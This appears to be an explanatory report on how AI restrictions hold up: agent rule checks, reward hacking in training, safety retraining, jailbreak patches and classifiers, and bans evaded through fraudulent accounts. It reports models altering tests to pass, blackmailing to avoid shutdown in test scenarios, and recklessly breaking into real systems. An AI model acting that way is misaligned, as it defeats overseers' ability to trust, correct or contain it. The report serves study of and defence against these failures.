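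Checks written for a particular project can restrict an agent with less harm to its performance. *ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) describes a program that turns written instructions into automatic checks and tells the agent which rule it has broken. On 300 programming tasks, compliance reached 88.3 percent, compared with 67.0 percent when the agent only read the rules, and the agents' code worked as well as before. Many of these rules concern coding style or the choice of tools, which an agent has little reason to resist. The result shows that rules can be enforced with little loss of performance when an acceptable alternative is readily available, but it doesn't show how well the checks would work on an agent with a strong reason to get around them.

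Other designs would include permitted alternatives in the restriction itself. *APPA* (2026) describes a system in which every refusal lists the routes that the policy still allows. For example, an agent that has read an internal support ticket might lose the right to post publicly, and the refusal could offer to pass the ticket through an approved filter first. This differs from the recovery hints that caused breaches in Lian and colleagues' experiments, because the list comes from the policy and not from a tool developer who doesn't know the policy. *The Detour Is the Danger* gives the idea some indirect support, since guidance after a block helped agents in that study finish permitted work.

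Another proposal is to charge agents for the permissions they hold. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) gives an example, with illustrative prices, of an agent repairing a program. The agent pays 93 units if it requests permission to change code only when it needs it, and 240 if it requests permission at the start and keeps it for 20 minutes. In a second example, an attacker has hijacked the agent, and the price of its access rises from 3.5 to 49.3 units a minute as it requests more. The rising price doesn't stop the theft of data, but a fixed ceiling on what the agent may do with that access does, regardless of the price.

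## Training a model out of one behaviour

Rules files and gates do not change the model. Developers can also try to train a behaviour out of the model, often by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes whatever scored well more likely. To penalise a behaviour, developers lower the score of attempts that contain it.

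*Reward hacking* means scoring well without doing the task as intended. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) examines programming exercises in which a model gets a software project with a known fault, and its reward depends on whether a set of tests passes afterwards. If an exercise is poorly protected, the model can either fix the fault or alter the tests so that they pass anyway. Both earn the same reward, so training reinforces both.

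Many training methods compare each attempt's score with the average for a group of attempts. Suppose a model attempts the same repair four times. One attempt repairs the fault, one fails, one alters the tests so that they pass, and one passes by a different shortcut. If passing scores 1 and failing scores 0, the average is 0.75, and each passing attempt is 0.25 above it. If the developers then learn to detect altered tests and score them 0, the average drops to 0.5, and the real repair and the other shortcut are each 0.5 above it. Training now makes altering the tests less likely, but it reinforces the other shortcut twice as strongly as before.

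A model can also learn too narrow a lesson from a penalty, as the cleaning robot did from its owner's ban on breaking white vases. If it loses reward for altering tests in programming exercises, it may learn "don't alter tests here" rather than "don't fake results". The penalty would then not discourage it from faking results in a financial report.

### Substitution and failure to generalise

Substitution occurs when a penalty pushes a model towards another shortcut. It differs from a failure to generalise, in which the correction works where developers applied it but does not change the model's behaviour elsewhere.

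Suppose a model cheats by route A in 20 percent of tasks and by route B in 5 percent, and training against A brings A to zero. If B rises to 20 percent, *s*, the share of blocked cheating that has moved to B, is 0.75. If B stays at 5 percent, no cheating has moved, but the training hasn't reduced B either. If B falls to 2 percent, some of the benefit has spread to B, an effect called diffusion of benefits. To tell these outcomes apart, researchers need the model's rate for B before the training and a comparison copy trained for just as long without the penalty.

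The remedies differ too. More varied examples may help a correction spread, but they do less good if the scoring still rewards B.

### Closing one exploit at a time

*Maco-RL* (2026), which describes a method for training agents, reports that models copied answers that the exercises had accidentally left accessible. The answers were in a project's recorded history, leftover built copies and duplicate source folders. The developers removed all three and protected the test files from changes, but a list of fixes can't show what the models did next. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recommends this kind of repair when the exercise has a gap. When the score itself rewards the wrong thing, developers generally have to change it.

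In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) repeatedly blocked a model's exploits and measured what happened next. They built 72 simulated rule systems, 32 of them based on real regulations with loopholes that institutions later closed. An open-weight model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, read the rules and the scoring scheme and wrote a strategy, which a simulator scored. The model was not asked to look for loopholes. Whenever a strategy exploited one, the researchers' system added a rule against it to the model's instructions, and any later strategy that broke that rule earned nothing.

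In the 32 systems based on real regulations, the model found an average of 61 percent of the loopholes on record. The same model found 43 percent when the researchers gave it the growing list of rules but didn't train it. Four other open-weight models found 46 to 52 percent after the same training.

The researchers then extended training from 10 rounds to 100 in five of the systems. Scores mostly peaked early, but new loopholes kept appearing until the end. Later low-scoring strategies often kept the mechanism of an earlier one and changed enough to satisfy the wording of the new rule, much as the nearest-unblocked-strategy argument predicts. Their low scores suggest that *q* was below 1 for many of these substitutes.

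Multiplying the scoring scheme's penalties by as much as 20 delayed the discovery of the first loophole, but the model still found most of those on record. A penalty has no effect on a strategy that doesn't incur it. Of the defences tested in three of the systems, reducing the variety of the model's attempts helped most, but it only lowered the share of loopholes found from 70 to 57 percent.

In a simulation of American drug-patent law, the order of the patches resembled that of real reforms. The first patch closed a loophole that Congress closed in 2003, and the next few resembled limits from a 2013 Supreme Court ruling. Later patches resembled bills that Congress has not passed. This is only one case, and Liu and colleagues say the order tends to match but is not guaranteed to.

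These experiments provide the clearest evidence of substitution during training, because the model kept pursuing the same score while the permitted routes to it narrowed. However, none of the three comparison methods involved training without the added rules, so the results can't show how many of the later loopholes the model would have found without them. The rules were also weak, and better ones might have left fewer loopholes. A model wrote them, and many blocked the visible way of scoring but not the mechanism behind it.

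### Training on the test and training on reasons

In fictional test scenarios, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Nearly all the safety exercises in their training were chats without tools. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Teaching Claude Why* that this had left a gap. They think that in unfamiliar situations with tools, the model fell back on expectations from its initial training text, including science fiction about badly behaved AIs. One piece of evidence was that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude.

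The researchers also considered whether later training had encouraged the misconduct. They rejected this explanation partly because behaviour improved during further reinforcement learning, even in a model without their new training material. So the blackmail looks like a failure to generalise, rather than a result of the safety exercises closing off another route to the model's goal.

They then compared ways of correcting Claude Sonnet 4. Three tests gave the model a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The table shows how often it misbehaved on average and the amount of training text in tokens (words and fragments of words).

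| Extra training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Scenarios like the tests, with good behaviour | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with ethical reasoning added | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

In the first set of scenarios, the assistant always resisted the temptation, but often without discussing it. For the second set, the researchers instructed the model writing the examples to consider things like honesty and human oversight, then deleted those instructions before training. The assistant behaved equally well in both sets, so the explanations in the second set account for most of the difference.

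The advice examples were much less like the tests. In each one, a user could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight, and asked the model what to do. The model itself took no action and used no tools. A model rewrote each answer to fit Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave and why. Training on the advice without this rewrite reduced misbehaviour only from 22 percent to 19, so the subject of the conversations had little effect by itself.

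On these three tests, training on scenarios with reasoning worked as well as training on advice, but it took 28 times as much text. In a separate automated audit of a wider range of misconduct, training on scenarios like the tests did not reduce misbehaviour, while the model trained on advice had the best overall result. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, had almost stopped blackmailing after training on such scenarios. But in situations very different from those scenarios, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had not trained on them.

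Kutasov and colleagues warn that training directly on a test can remove the sign of a problem without fixing the problem. They still consider direct training sensible for a narrow fault, such as susceptibility to one particular jailbreak. Their audit results suggest that the training failed to generalise, since they report that misconduct elsewhere did not fall, but they do not report that it rose to replace the lost blackmail.

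The researchers also took a model that had not yet had its usual safety training and trained it on documents about the constitution and fiction about AIs behaving well. Its blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. In one comparison, adding about 12,000 stories to the documents cut misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers don't know which feature of the stories matters, and any collection of stories about kind, ethical AIs might work equally well.

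The benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. The model also improved slightly faster on the three tests when the researchers changed the older chat exercises only by adding descriptions of tools it never needed.

These methods address gaps in what a model has learned. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that the methods would stop reward hacking in exercises that encourage it. Better reasons may make a model less inclined to cheat, but if cheating is still rewarded, each successful attempt makes it more inclined to.

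### How far corrections carry

Anthropic had found a similar gap in late 2025, in a study of misalignment caused by reward hacking. Chat-style safety training fixed the model's behaviour in chats but left problems in agentic tasks. This also looks like a failure to generalise, because chats and agentic tasks are different settings, not two routes to one goal. It would be substitution only if the agentic problems had grown because training had blocked misconduct in chats.

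The problem persists. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026), who works on Anthropic's research into the inner workings of models, wrote in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a general judgement from someone close to the work, and Lindsey gives no rate to compare with the results in *Teaching Claude Why*.

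In four security incidents in 2026, Claude models broke into real outside systems during exercises that the company running them had mistakenly connected to the internet. Anthropic found that the models had disregarded evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic's pre-release audits had not warned of anything so severe, partly because they had never combined mixed evidence about whether systems were real with a task that had no permitted solution.

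When Anthropic recreated such a task, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of runs, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models. The company couldn't identify a single cause in training. However, adding more alignment exercises reduced biased reasoning on a test it had kept out of training, which is evidence that broader training can carry over. The comparison between released models is weaker evidence, because those models differ in many other ways.

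Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report more encouraging results in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They used AI agents built with Claude Opus 4.8 to search for training methods to reduce ten kinds of failure, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer behavioural audits, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced human researchers, each with up to eight hours, produced less effective methods.

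Each of these agents worked on several benchmarks for the same failure at once. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) reports three for privacy violations. That variety may explain why the corrections generalised more widely than training on scenarios modelled on one family of tests. Researchers also already knew how to measure these failures, but not the combination of circumstances that led to the security incidents.

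### Allowing the shortcut, or removing what it taught

In its late-2025 study, Anthropic also tried telling the model during training that the shortcut was allowed, instead of penalising its use. Reward hacking then led to less misbehaviour elsewhere. A likely reason is that rewarding a model for cheating teaches it that cheating is acceptable, and it is less likely to learn this if the shortcut is permitted.

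*Countdown-Code* (2026) tested this approach, called *inoculation prompting*, on two small models solving arithmetic puzzles. When their instructions mentioned the loophole, both models exploited it in nearly every attempt. When the researchers removed the mention, the models almost stopped exploiting it. Narrow learning was useful here because the models had learned to exploit the loophole only when the instructions mentioned it. In an earlier study of the method, however, Anthropic found that longer training sometimes weakened the effect and that it might be hard to predict which instruction would work best.

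Penalising the visible signs of a behaviour can teach a model to hide it. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) tests an alternative to penalties. When a monitor detects a reward hack, the method confines what the model learns from it to a separate set of parameters, which the researchers delete after training. In their experiments, this also prevented hacks that the monitor couldn't detect, and the model still learned the intended task. They tested only small models and simple monitors.

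The technical paper *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) uses a version of the arithmetic puzzles that could help measure substitution. Every puzzle allows three kinds of hack, which the model used in 2.0, 1.6 and 0.8 percent of attempts before reinforcement learning. Researchers could penalise one hack, leave the other two available, and compare the results with a model trained without the penalty. If the penalised model used the other two hacks more often than the unpenalised model, that would be substitution. If it used them equally often, the correction would have failed to generalise.

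## Tests of jailbreak patches

A jailbreak patch has to withstand people, who can keep trying and share whatever works, whereas a training penalty has to withstand the model's own search for reward. Companies patch jailbreaks in four main ways, which differ in how much they cover.

The narrowest patch refuses a known input. A filter looks for the text of a circulated attack, or a pattern in it, so it covers one phrasing and perhaps some close variants. Timm, Struppek and colleagues at the research nonprofit FAR.AI assumed developers had such patches when they designed the tests in *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). They expected published attacks to fail word for word, but the ideas behind them to work in a new form. Not every developer has patched known attacks, however. According to FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026), a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged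 on DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

A company can also collect attacks that worked and retrain the model, or a filter in front of it, to refuse them. This blocks similar phrasings as well, and how many it blocks depends on what the model learns from the examples.

A separate classifier is a model that reads the user's input and the main model's output and blocks forbidden material. It targets the harmful content itself, however the user phrases the request. In that respect it resembles Lian and colleagues' effect-level denial, except that the classifier has to judge whether the effect is present and can be wrong.

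Finally, a company can monitor for successful jailbreaks and update its defences quickly. This limits how long a jailbreak keeps working, but how many of its variants also stop working depends on the repair.

### Learning from a few examples

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested how well a quick patch blocks attacks beyond the examples it was built from. They used six known attack strategies and three models, now old, each with an input filter. The defence learned from as few as one successful example of each strategy, plus up to 1,000 imitations per strategy written by another model. The researchers then tested it on new attacks of the same kind and on variants altered in ways those examples did not cover.

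Retraining the filter worked best. After one example per strategy, it cut the success rate of familiar attacks by 99.6 percent and that of unseen variants by 93.6 percent. A filter made of text patterns also did well on familiar attacks but lost much more of its effect on the variants. The same example can therefore produce a narrow patch or a fairly broad one, depending on the method.

Much of the retrained filter's breadth came from the imitations. It let through about 12 percent of attacks across both test sets when trained without them, compared with 1.3 percent when trained with the full number. Retraining barely increased its refusals of harmless requests.

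However, the "unseen" attacks were variants of the same six strategies, and nobody designed them to beat the retrained filter. Peng and colleagues also assumed that a company can recognise a successful jailbreak after it happens. They consider fast patching a reasonable defence when an attacker needs a long series of answers, since the company may block the jailbreak partway through. If a single answer can cause great harm, the patch comes too late.

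Anthropic had to patch a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, after Amazon researchers got the model to identify some software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Their report led to the US restrictions on Fable and Mythos. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. Anthropic gave no figure for variants of the technique.

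The patch probably prevented very little harm. In one case Fable 5 had written code to demonstrate how an attacker could exploit a vulnerability, but all eight other models that Anthropic tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic attributes this to a "safety margin". It sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that a minor jailbreak reaches only those. The margin lowers *q*, the share of the unwanted effect that a jailbreak recovers, but it also blocks ordinary users whose requests fall inside it.

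### Constitutional classifiers

Anthropic's main defence of this kind dates from early 2025. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) started from a written list of permitted and forbidden content, called a constitution, which is a different document from the one that describes Claude's character. For chemical weapons, the list permits explanations of school chemistry and forbids help with producing restricted chemicals at scale. A model generated training examples from the list, and the researchers used them to train two classifiers. One reads the user's input, and the other scores the protected model's answer as it is written and can cut it off partway.

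About 183 participants tested a prototype, spending an estimated 4,720 hours trying to get it to answer ten forbidden questions for rewards of up to $15,000. They were looking for a *universal jailbreak*, one that works on nearly all requests in a domain. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model gives. The most successful participant got fully detailed answers to six questions, using several jailbreaks. But the prototype also refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic, which would make it useless as a product.

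A second, practical version raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7 percent. In an automated test on chemical weapons, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 percent to under 5 percent. But the thousands of hours of human attacks were on the prototype, so the 2025 results don't show how well the practical version would have resisted them.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) filled much of that gap in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They had people attack four systems, all with low refusal rates. In the table, a serious jailbreak is one that got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model gives. The compute figures are relative to the first system, not to the model it protects.

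| System | Serious jailbreaks found | Attempts | Ordinary requests refused | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Cheap classifier first, stronger one if needed | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Internal probe first, stronger classifier if needed | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

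The second system checks each answer together with its question, because an answer can look harmless by itself, but this takes more computation. The third reduces computation by having a small classifier check everything and pass about a tenth of the traffic to a larger one. The small classifier refuses nothing itself, so it can flag borderline cases without blocking them. The fourth uses a *probe* for its first check, a simple calculation on signals the protected model has already produced, which adds almost no computation.

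Participants spent about 1,736 hours on the fourth system. They found one serious jailbreak, which took 30 hours, and none that got the system to answer all eight questions.

The evidence for the savings in computing is much stronger than the evidence for the last gain in security. If the fourth system were as weak as the first, 198,000 attempts would produce between three and four serious jailbreaks on average, but would still produce one or none about 12 percent of the time by chance. The result also depends on who is attacking. No participant in the reward programme found a universal jailbreak for the third system, but outside experts did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

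Getting past a classifier can also make the model less useful. Two attacks on the older system reduced Claude Opus 4's score on a hard multiple-choice science test from 74.2 percent to 49 and 32.3 percent. After subtracting the 25 percent expected from guessing, we find that the model kept about 49 and 15 percent of its ability, which gives a rough idea of *q*. Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find methods that preserve more.

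### Expert time

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has tracked how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. For biological misuse, the experts needed 10 minutes to jailbreak the first system, because a publicly known weakness still worked. The second required a new attack and took more than 7 hours, roughly 40 times as long. The institute had also jailbroken every other system it had tested.

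Two systems are too few to establish a trend, and biological misuse is among the best-defended areas. The institute found jailbreaks much faster in most other areas. Model capability explained only about 10 percent of the variation in how well models resisted attack, and the institute attributes most of the rest to how much effort companies put into their defences.

xAI's Grok shows how local an improvement can be. Timm and colleagues found ten universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 when experts chose the attacks, and none in Grok 4.5. In the chemical, nuclear, explosives and cyber categories, the newer model had as many as before or more. Whatever xAI changed, it doesn't seem to have spread beyond biology.

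In cybersecurity, developing a universal jailbreak still took only hours in 2026. The institute developed one for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours, The Decoder reported. OpenAI updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version. According to Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, the system card for GPT-5.6 (OpenAI's safety report on the model) records that the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. These attacks seemed to leave the model's hacking ability intact, so *q* was close to 1. OpenAI said it had mitigated the specific attacks reported, but it is unclear how many similar attacks still worked.

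### Why a fixed test flatters a patch

Suppose a tester tries 1,000 attacks and a patch stops 990 of them, for a success rate of 1 percent. But a real attacker can keep trying attacks until one works and then reuse it. An attacker who tries them in random order would need about 91 attempts on average to find one of the ten that still work. If that attack is universal, meaning that it works for almost any request, reusing it would raise the attacker's success rate from 1 percent to nearly 100 percent.

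The attacks in a fixed set are also usually ones that worked on earlier systems, and the developers may have trained the patch on similar ones. Testers can avoid some of this problem by keeping certain kinds of attack out of the training data, as Sharma and colleagues did for their 86-to-5 percent result. But those attacks still can't adapt to the new defence.

Timm and colleagues call an attack *static* if it ignores the target's replies and *dynamic* if it uses them to search for a better attack. Dynamic attacks have generally got past defences that stopped static ones. A patch needs to be tested against dynamic attacks because the people it is meant to stop will also adapt.

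Even without adaptation, a tester's skill greatly affects how many attacks succeed. In Timm and colleagues' tests, 6.3 percent of 1,000 randomly assembled attacks were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 in at least one domain, meaning they worked on more than three quarters of that domain's requests. Of 500 attacks that experts assembled, 77 percent were universal jailbreaks. For Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the share rose from 1.8 to 46 percent. The expert attacks mostly exploited the same weak areas as the random ones, but more effectively.

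The same tests found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, although the UK institute had found some in every round before launch. OpenAI's repairs may explain part of the difference, but Timm and colleagues did not test dynamic attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's summary of the results, warns that a clean result does not certify that a model is safe.

Cisco tested 15 models with single requests and with iterative attacks over several turns. Claude Opus 4.5's failure rate rose from 2.19 percent on single requests to 11.16 percent on the longer attacks, and GPT-5.4's rose from 2.74 to 24.68 percent. Three Amazon models failed less often against the longer attacks, so single-request tests don't always underestimate a model's failure rate.

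Low success rates per attempt also need careful interpretation, because attackers can try repeatedly. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives a 1.4 percent chance that one attempt gets past GPT-6.2 Astra's chemical safeguards, and 5.7 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after about 50 tries on the first model and 12 on the second. But real attempts aren't independent. An attacker who learns from each refusal may need fewer tries, and one who keeps repeating a bad idea will keep failing.

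Human testing can instead underestimate a defence. Many of the best-scoring reports in Sharma and colleagues' reward programme exploited the automatic grading, earning points for answers that were much less useful than their scores implied. The prototype may therefore have been somewhat stronger than the results suggest.

### An endless series or a rising price

This record could mean that patching never ends. The UK institute has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has reported on, and Anthropic says it is probably impossible to make any model fully robust. Peng and colleagues point to computer vision, where a decade of work and thousands of papers on a similar problem brought only "limited progress". If so, attackers respond to each patch by moving to the nearest phrasing it missed, as Yudkowsky's argument implies.

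The other reading is that attackers pay more after each patch, and most of them stop. FAR.AI estimates that finding a universal jailbreak with its tools would cost $58 for Grok 4.5, $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and more than $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, if one exists. These are the costs of searching with static attacks, not market prices, but a 200-fold difference would deter many attackers.

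Both readings can be true of the same patch. Suppose 100 people use a jailbreak, and five of them cause half the harm. A patch raises the time needed to find a new one from ten minutes to seven hours, so 95 people give up and only those five persist. Measured by harm, *s* is 0.5. If the new jailbreak preserves half of the model's ability, *q* is also 0.5, and the patch has cut the harm by 75 percent even though every determined attacker succeeded. If it preserves all of the model's ability, the cut is 50 percent.

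Sharing can undo this. If one of the five publishes the new jailbreak, the other 95 can copy it in minutes. All the activity then returns (*q* = 1), and the patch achieves nothing until the company closes the new route. Fast updates therefore matter most where jailbreaks spread. Fast updates also limit how many times an attacker can use each jailbreak. Someone who values each answer at an hour's work won't spend seven hours finding a jailbreak that the company will close after five uses.

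Long projects give the defender a further advantage. Sharma and colleagues modelled a process with many steps in which an attacker has a 60 percent chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. The chance of getting detailed answers at ten steps in a row is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 percent. This overstates the defender's advantage, because an attacker can ask again. With two independent tries per step, the chance rises to 17 percent. But a second try helps only someone who can tell that the first answer was inadequate, and a novice often can't. The model also treats all steps as equally hard and leaves out what an attacker could learn elsewhere.

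The argument that patches help by making jailbreaks harder is strongest for attackers who are numerous, impatient and in need of a lot of help. It is weak against a well-funded group that needs one answer, and it fails if people can switch to a less protected model. The leading open-weight model, for instance, gave forbidden help on 44 percent of the cyber requests that Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026) describe in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*. Finding jailbreaks may also take attackers less effort as AI does more of the searching.

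If some jailbreak always exists, companies and governments have to decide which ones matter. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, proposed a severity rating modelled on the one for software vulnerabilities (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). The rating is based on how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how widely it works and how easy it is to use. The Fable 5 jailbreak would score very low on added abilities, since weaker models could do the same work.

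The US government had nevertheless restricted the model because of it. Anthropic objected at the time that the same standard, applied to every company, "would essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic was defending its own product, but the institute's results support the objection, because a ban on models with any universal jailbreak would have covered every system in the institute's 2025 report.

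## What AI companies' records show about banned users and uses

A jailbreak patch changes what a model will answer for all users. Companies can also act against individual users who break their usage policies. Anthropic's policy forbids developing weapons, profiling people without their consent and running networks of fake social media accounts, among other things. A separate policy lists the countries where the company offers its service.

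Besides refusing requests and closing accounts, companies can control who gets an account. Regional blocks exclude customers based on their location or ownership, and identity checks make it harder to open an account under a false name. Anthropic says in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that it tightened these checks for education, security research and start-up accounts, which fraudsters had exploited most. A company can also answer a risky request with a weaker model, as Anthropic does for Fable 5. Under verified access, a company offers a capability only to people whose identity and purpose it has checked.

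### Who comes back

OpenAI disrupted and reported more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025, according to its report *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). The report also describes an influence operation, probably Russian, that had returned after an earlier ban and was using ChatGPT to write video prompts, apparently for other companies' models.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers December 2025 to August 2026 and describes 37 cases of hacking, propaganda, surveillance, weapons work, biological research and fraud, not counting attempts to copy its models. Anthropic says that a group got back in after a ban in only one case, which involved a platform that gave dozens of life scientists in blocked countries access to Claude. Anthropic's classifier had stopped a request for help with a grant application that proposed making a mosquito-borne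 virus more transmissible. In May 2026, the company banned the accounts behind the platform and worked with partners to take down the network that connected it to Claude.

The operator returned within days and was developing the platform under new identities within weeks. The developer also changed the platform to send biology questions to other companies' more permissive models. A test run before release failed if a question that Claude would refuse reached Claude.

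If the aim was to keep Claude from helping with dangerous experiments, the classifier largely succeeded, since the developer stopped sending Claude questions it would refuse, though Claude still helped edit the research write-ups. Whether the restriction kept the researchers from getting such help from any AI model depends on how good the other models' answers were, which Anthropic can't see.

Two more of the 37 cases show signs of an earlier ban. In one, a reseller logged in through the same proxies as a group of accounts that Anthropic had already banned. In the other, Anthropic found a Kenyan propaganda account after OpenAI warned it about a repeat offender on OpenAI's service.

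That makes at least three in 37, or 8 percent. The other 34 may have given up, moved to another company or come back without Anthropic recognising them. The report doesn't identify any group that gave up. Anthropic also chose its most notable cases, so they are weak evidence of what ordinary users do after losing an account.

An AI company can't read a rival's logs, and it has no logs for a model that someone runs on a private computer. Its records can therefore show that some banned users return, but the company can't use them to calculate *s*, the share of blocked activity that moves elsewhere.

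The number of banned accounts is a poor measure of how many people were stopped, because one person can use many accounts. One man in rural Bangladesh used 29 Claude accounts in rotation to produce fake news. If Anthropic had banned 28 of them, it would have recorded 28 bans, but he could have kept using the last one.

### What people do after a refusal

A refusal leaves the user on the service, so the company can see what the user does next. A Russian operator producing propaganda in the Central African Republic wanted Claude to name real people as militants so that the security services would act against them. Claude refused, and the operator switched to claims from anonymous sources. The propaganda was probably less dangerous to those people without their names, so *q*, the share of the original harm that the substitute caused, was probably below 1.

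Refusal achieved much less in a Chinese case, where Claude declined to write a weekly report for a programme that suppresses dissent but, after further prompting, produced guidance that named ten private citizens as targets. Claude refused nine of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian malware developer, but was less consistent when the purpose was harder to see.

ChatGPT refused to help someone linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). The same user had also asked it to edit status reports on a wider set of covert operations. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) cites a Chinese influence operator as an example of someone who used more than one AI model. When one company refuses to help such people, they still have other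 models to use. At least five of the groups in Anthropic's 37 cases also used other models, and a network of fake dating apps used each company's model for a separate task.

Sometimes the nearest substitute is an older model from the same company. A researcher in a blocked country spent several weeks and thousands of messages planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic's classifiers block such work on its stronger models, so the researcher did all of it on Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged that these two gave mostly clerical help, much less than a stronger model would have. The company was assessing its own safeguard, but its judgment is consistent with both models' poor performance at expert biology. The researcher switched completely (*s* = 1), but the restriction still held back most of the help because *q* was low.

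### Copying models through fraudulent accounts

The largest known evasion of account bans involves *distillation*, training one model on the answers of a stronger one. AI companies often distill their own models, but Anthropic forbids competitors to distill Claude. In February 2026 it accused three Chinese companies of doing so through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It counted over 150,000 exchanges by DeepSeek, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 13 million by MiniMax. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

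The companies reached Claude through commercial services that resell access. One service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed their copying requests with those of unrelated customers. Whenever Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

The practice continued after the accusations. In its September report, Anthropic described campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories since February, and at least two of the three companies it had named before, Moonshot and DeepSeek, were still using Claude's answers for training. The largest campaign came from Alibaba. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts* (2026) reported that Anthropic had told US senators in June of about 25,000 fake accounts and 28.8 million exchanges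 between April and June. By September, Anthropic had counted over 151 million exchanges between May and July. Alibaba had two main pools of accounts, and when Anthropic banned the nearly 5,000 accounts in the first, the traffic quickly moved to the second.

At its peak, Alibaba's campaign made nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. Against a campaign this large, how quickly Anthropic bans accounts matters far more than how many it bans. If a replacement account costs $10 and Anthropic takes a day to find and ban each one, the bans add just over 1 cent to the cost of an exchange. If it takes an hour, they add about 28 cents.

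An April 2026 report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, a congressional committee on competition with China, collected accounts of similar activity from other American companies. OpenAI said that most of the copying attempts it had seen appeared to come from China and a few from Russia. Google reported a sharp rise in attempts to copy its Gemini models, not all of them Chinese, including one campaign of more than 100,000 prompts.

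It is less clear how much the copying helped. Anthropic says that its own experiments produced large gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, and that Alibaba used the material in three generations of its Qwen models. American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation in a September advisory. However, EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that none of these disclosures measures how much of China's progress in AI comes from distillation. Anthropic also has an interest in the answer because it campaigns for tighter export controls.

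### The regional block

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, citing "legal, regulatory, and security risks" (The Hacker News, 2026). In September 2025 it extended the block to companies under Chinese control, wherever they operate. If the block had covered only the country, a Chinese firm could have signed up through a subsidiary in Singapore instead.

The wider block closed the legal route, and a large illegal market developed alongside it. The House committee found that Chinese users and firms kept their access after American companies tightened their controls. One wholesaler supplied more than 70 smaller resellers and handled over $1 million of model use a day. Another operator claimed more than 20,000 customers. On a Chinese shopping site, the top listings for Claude showed 50,000 sales at a fraction of the official price.

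안 (2026) reports in a ZDNet Korea column, *중국의 토큰 그레이마켓...미국AI 정가 10%에 판매*, that six of about 30 firms in one Beijing office building sell access to American models at around 10 percent of the list price. Smuggled goods usually cost more than legal ones because the buyer pays for the smuggler's risk. This market can undercut the official price partly because some resellers use stolen credentials, so someone else pays for the usage.

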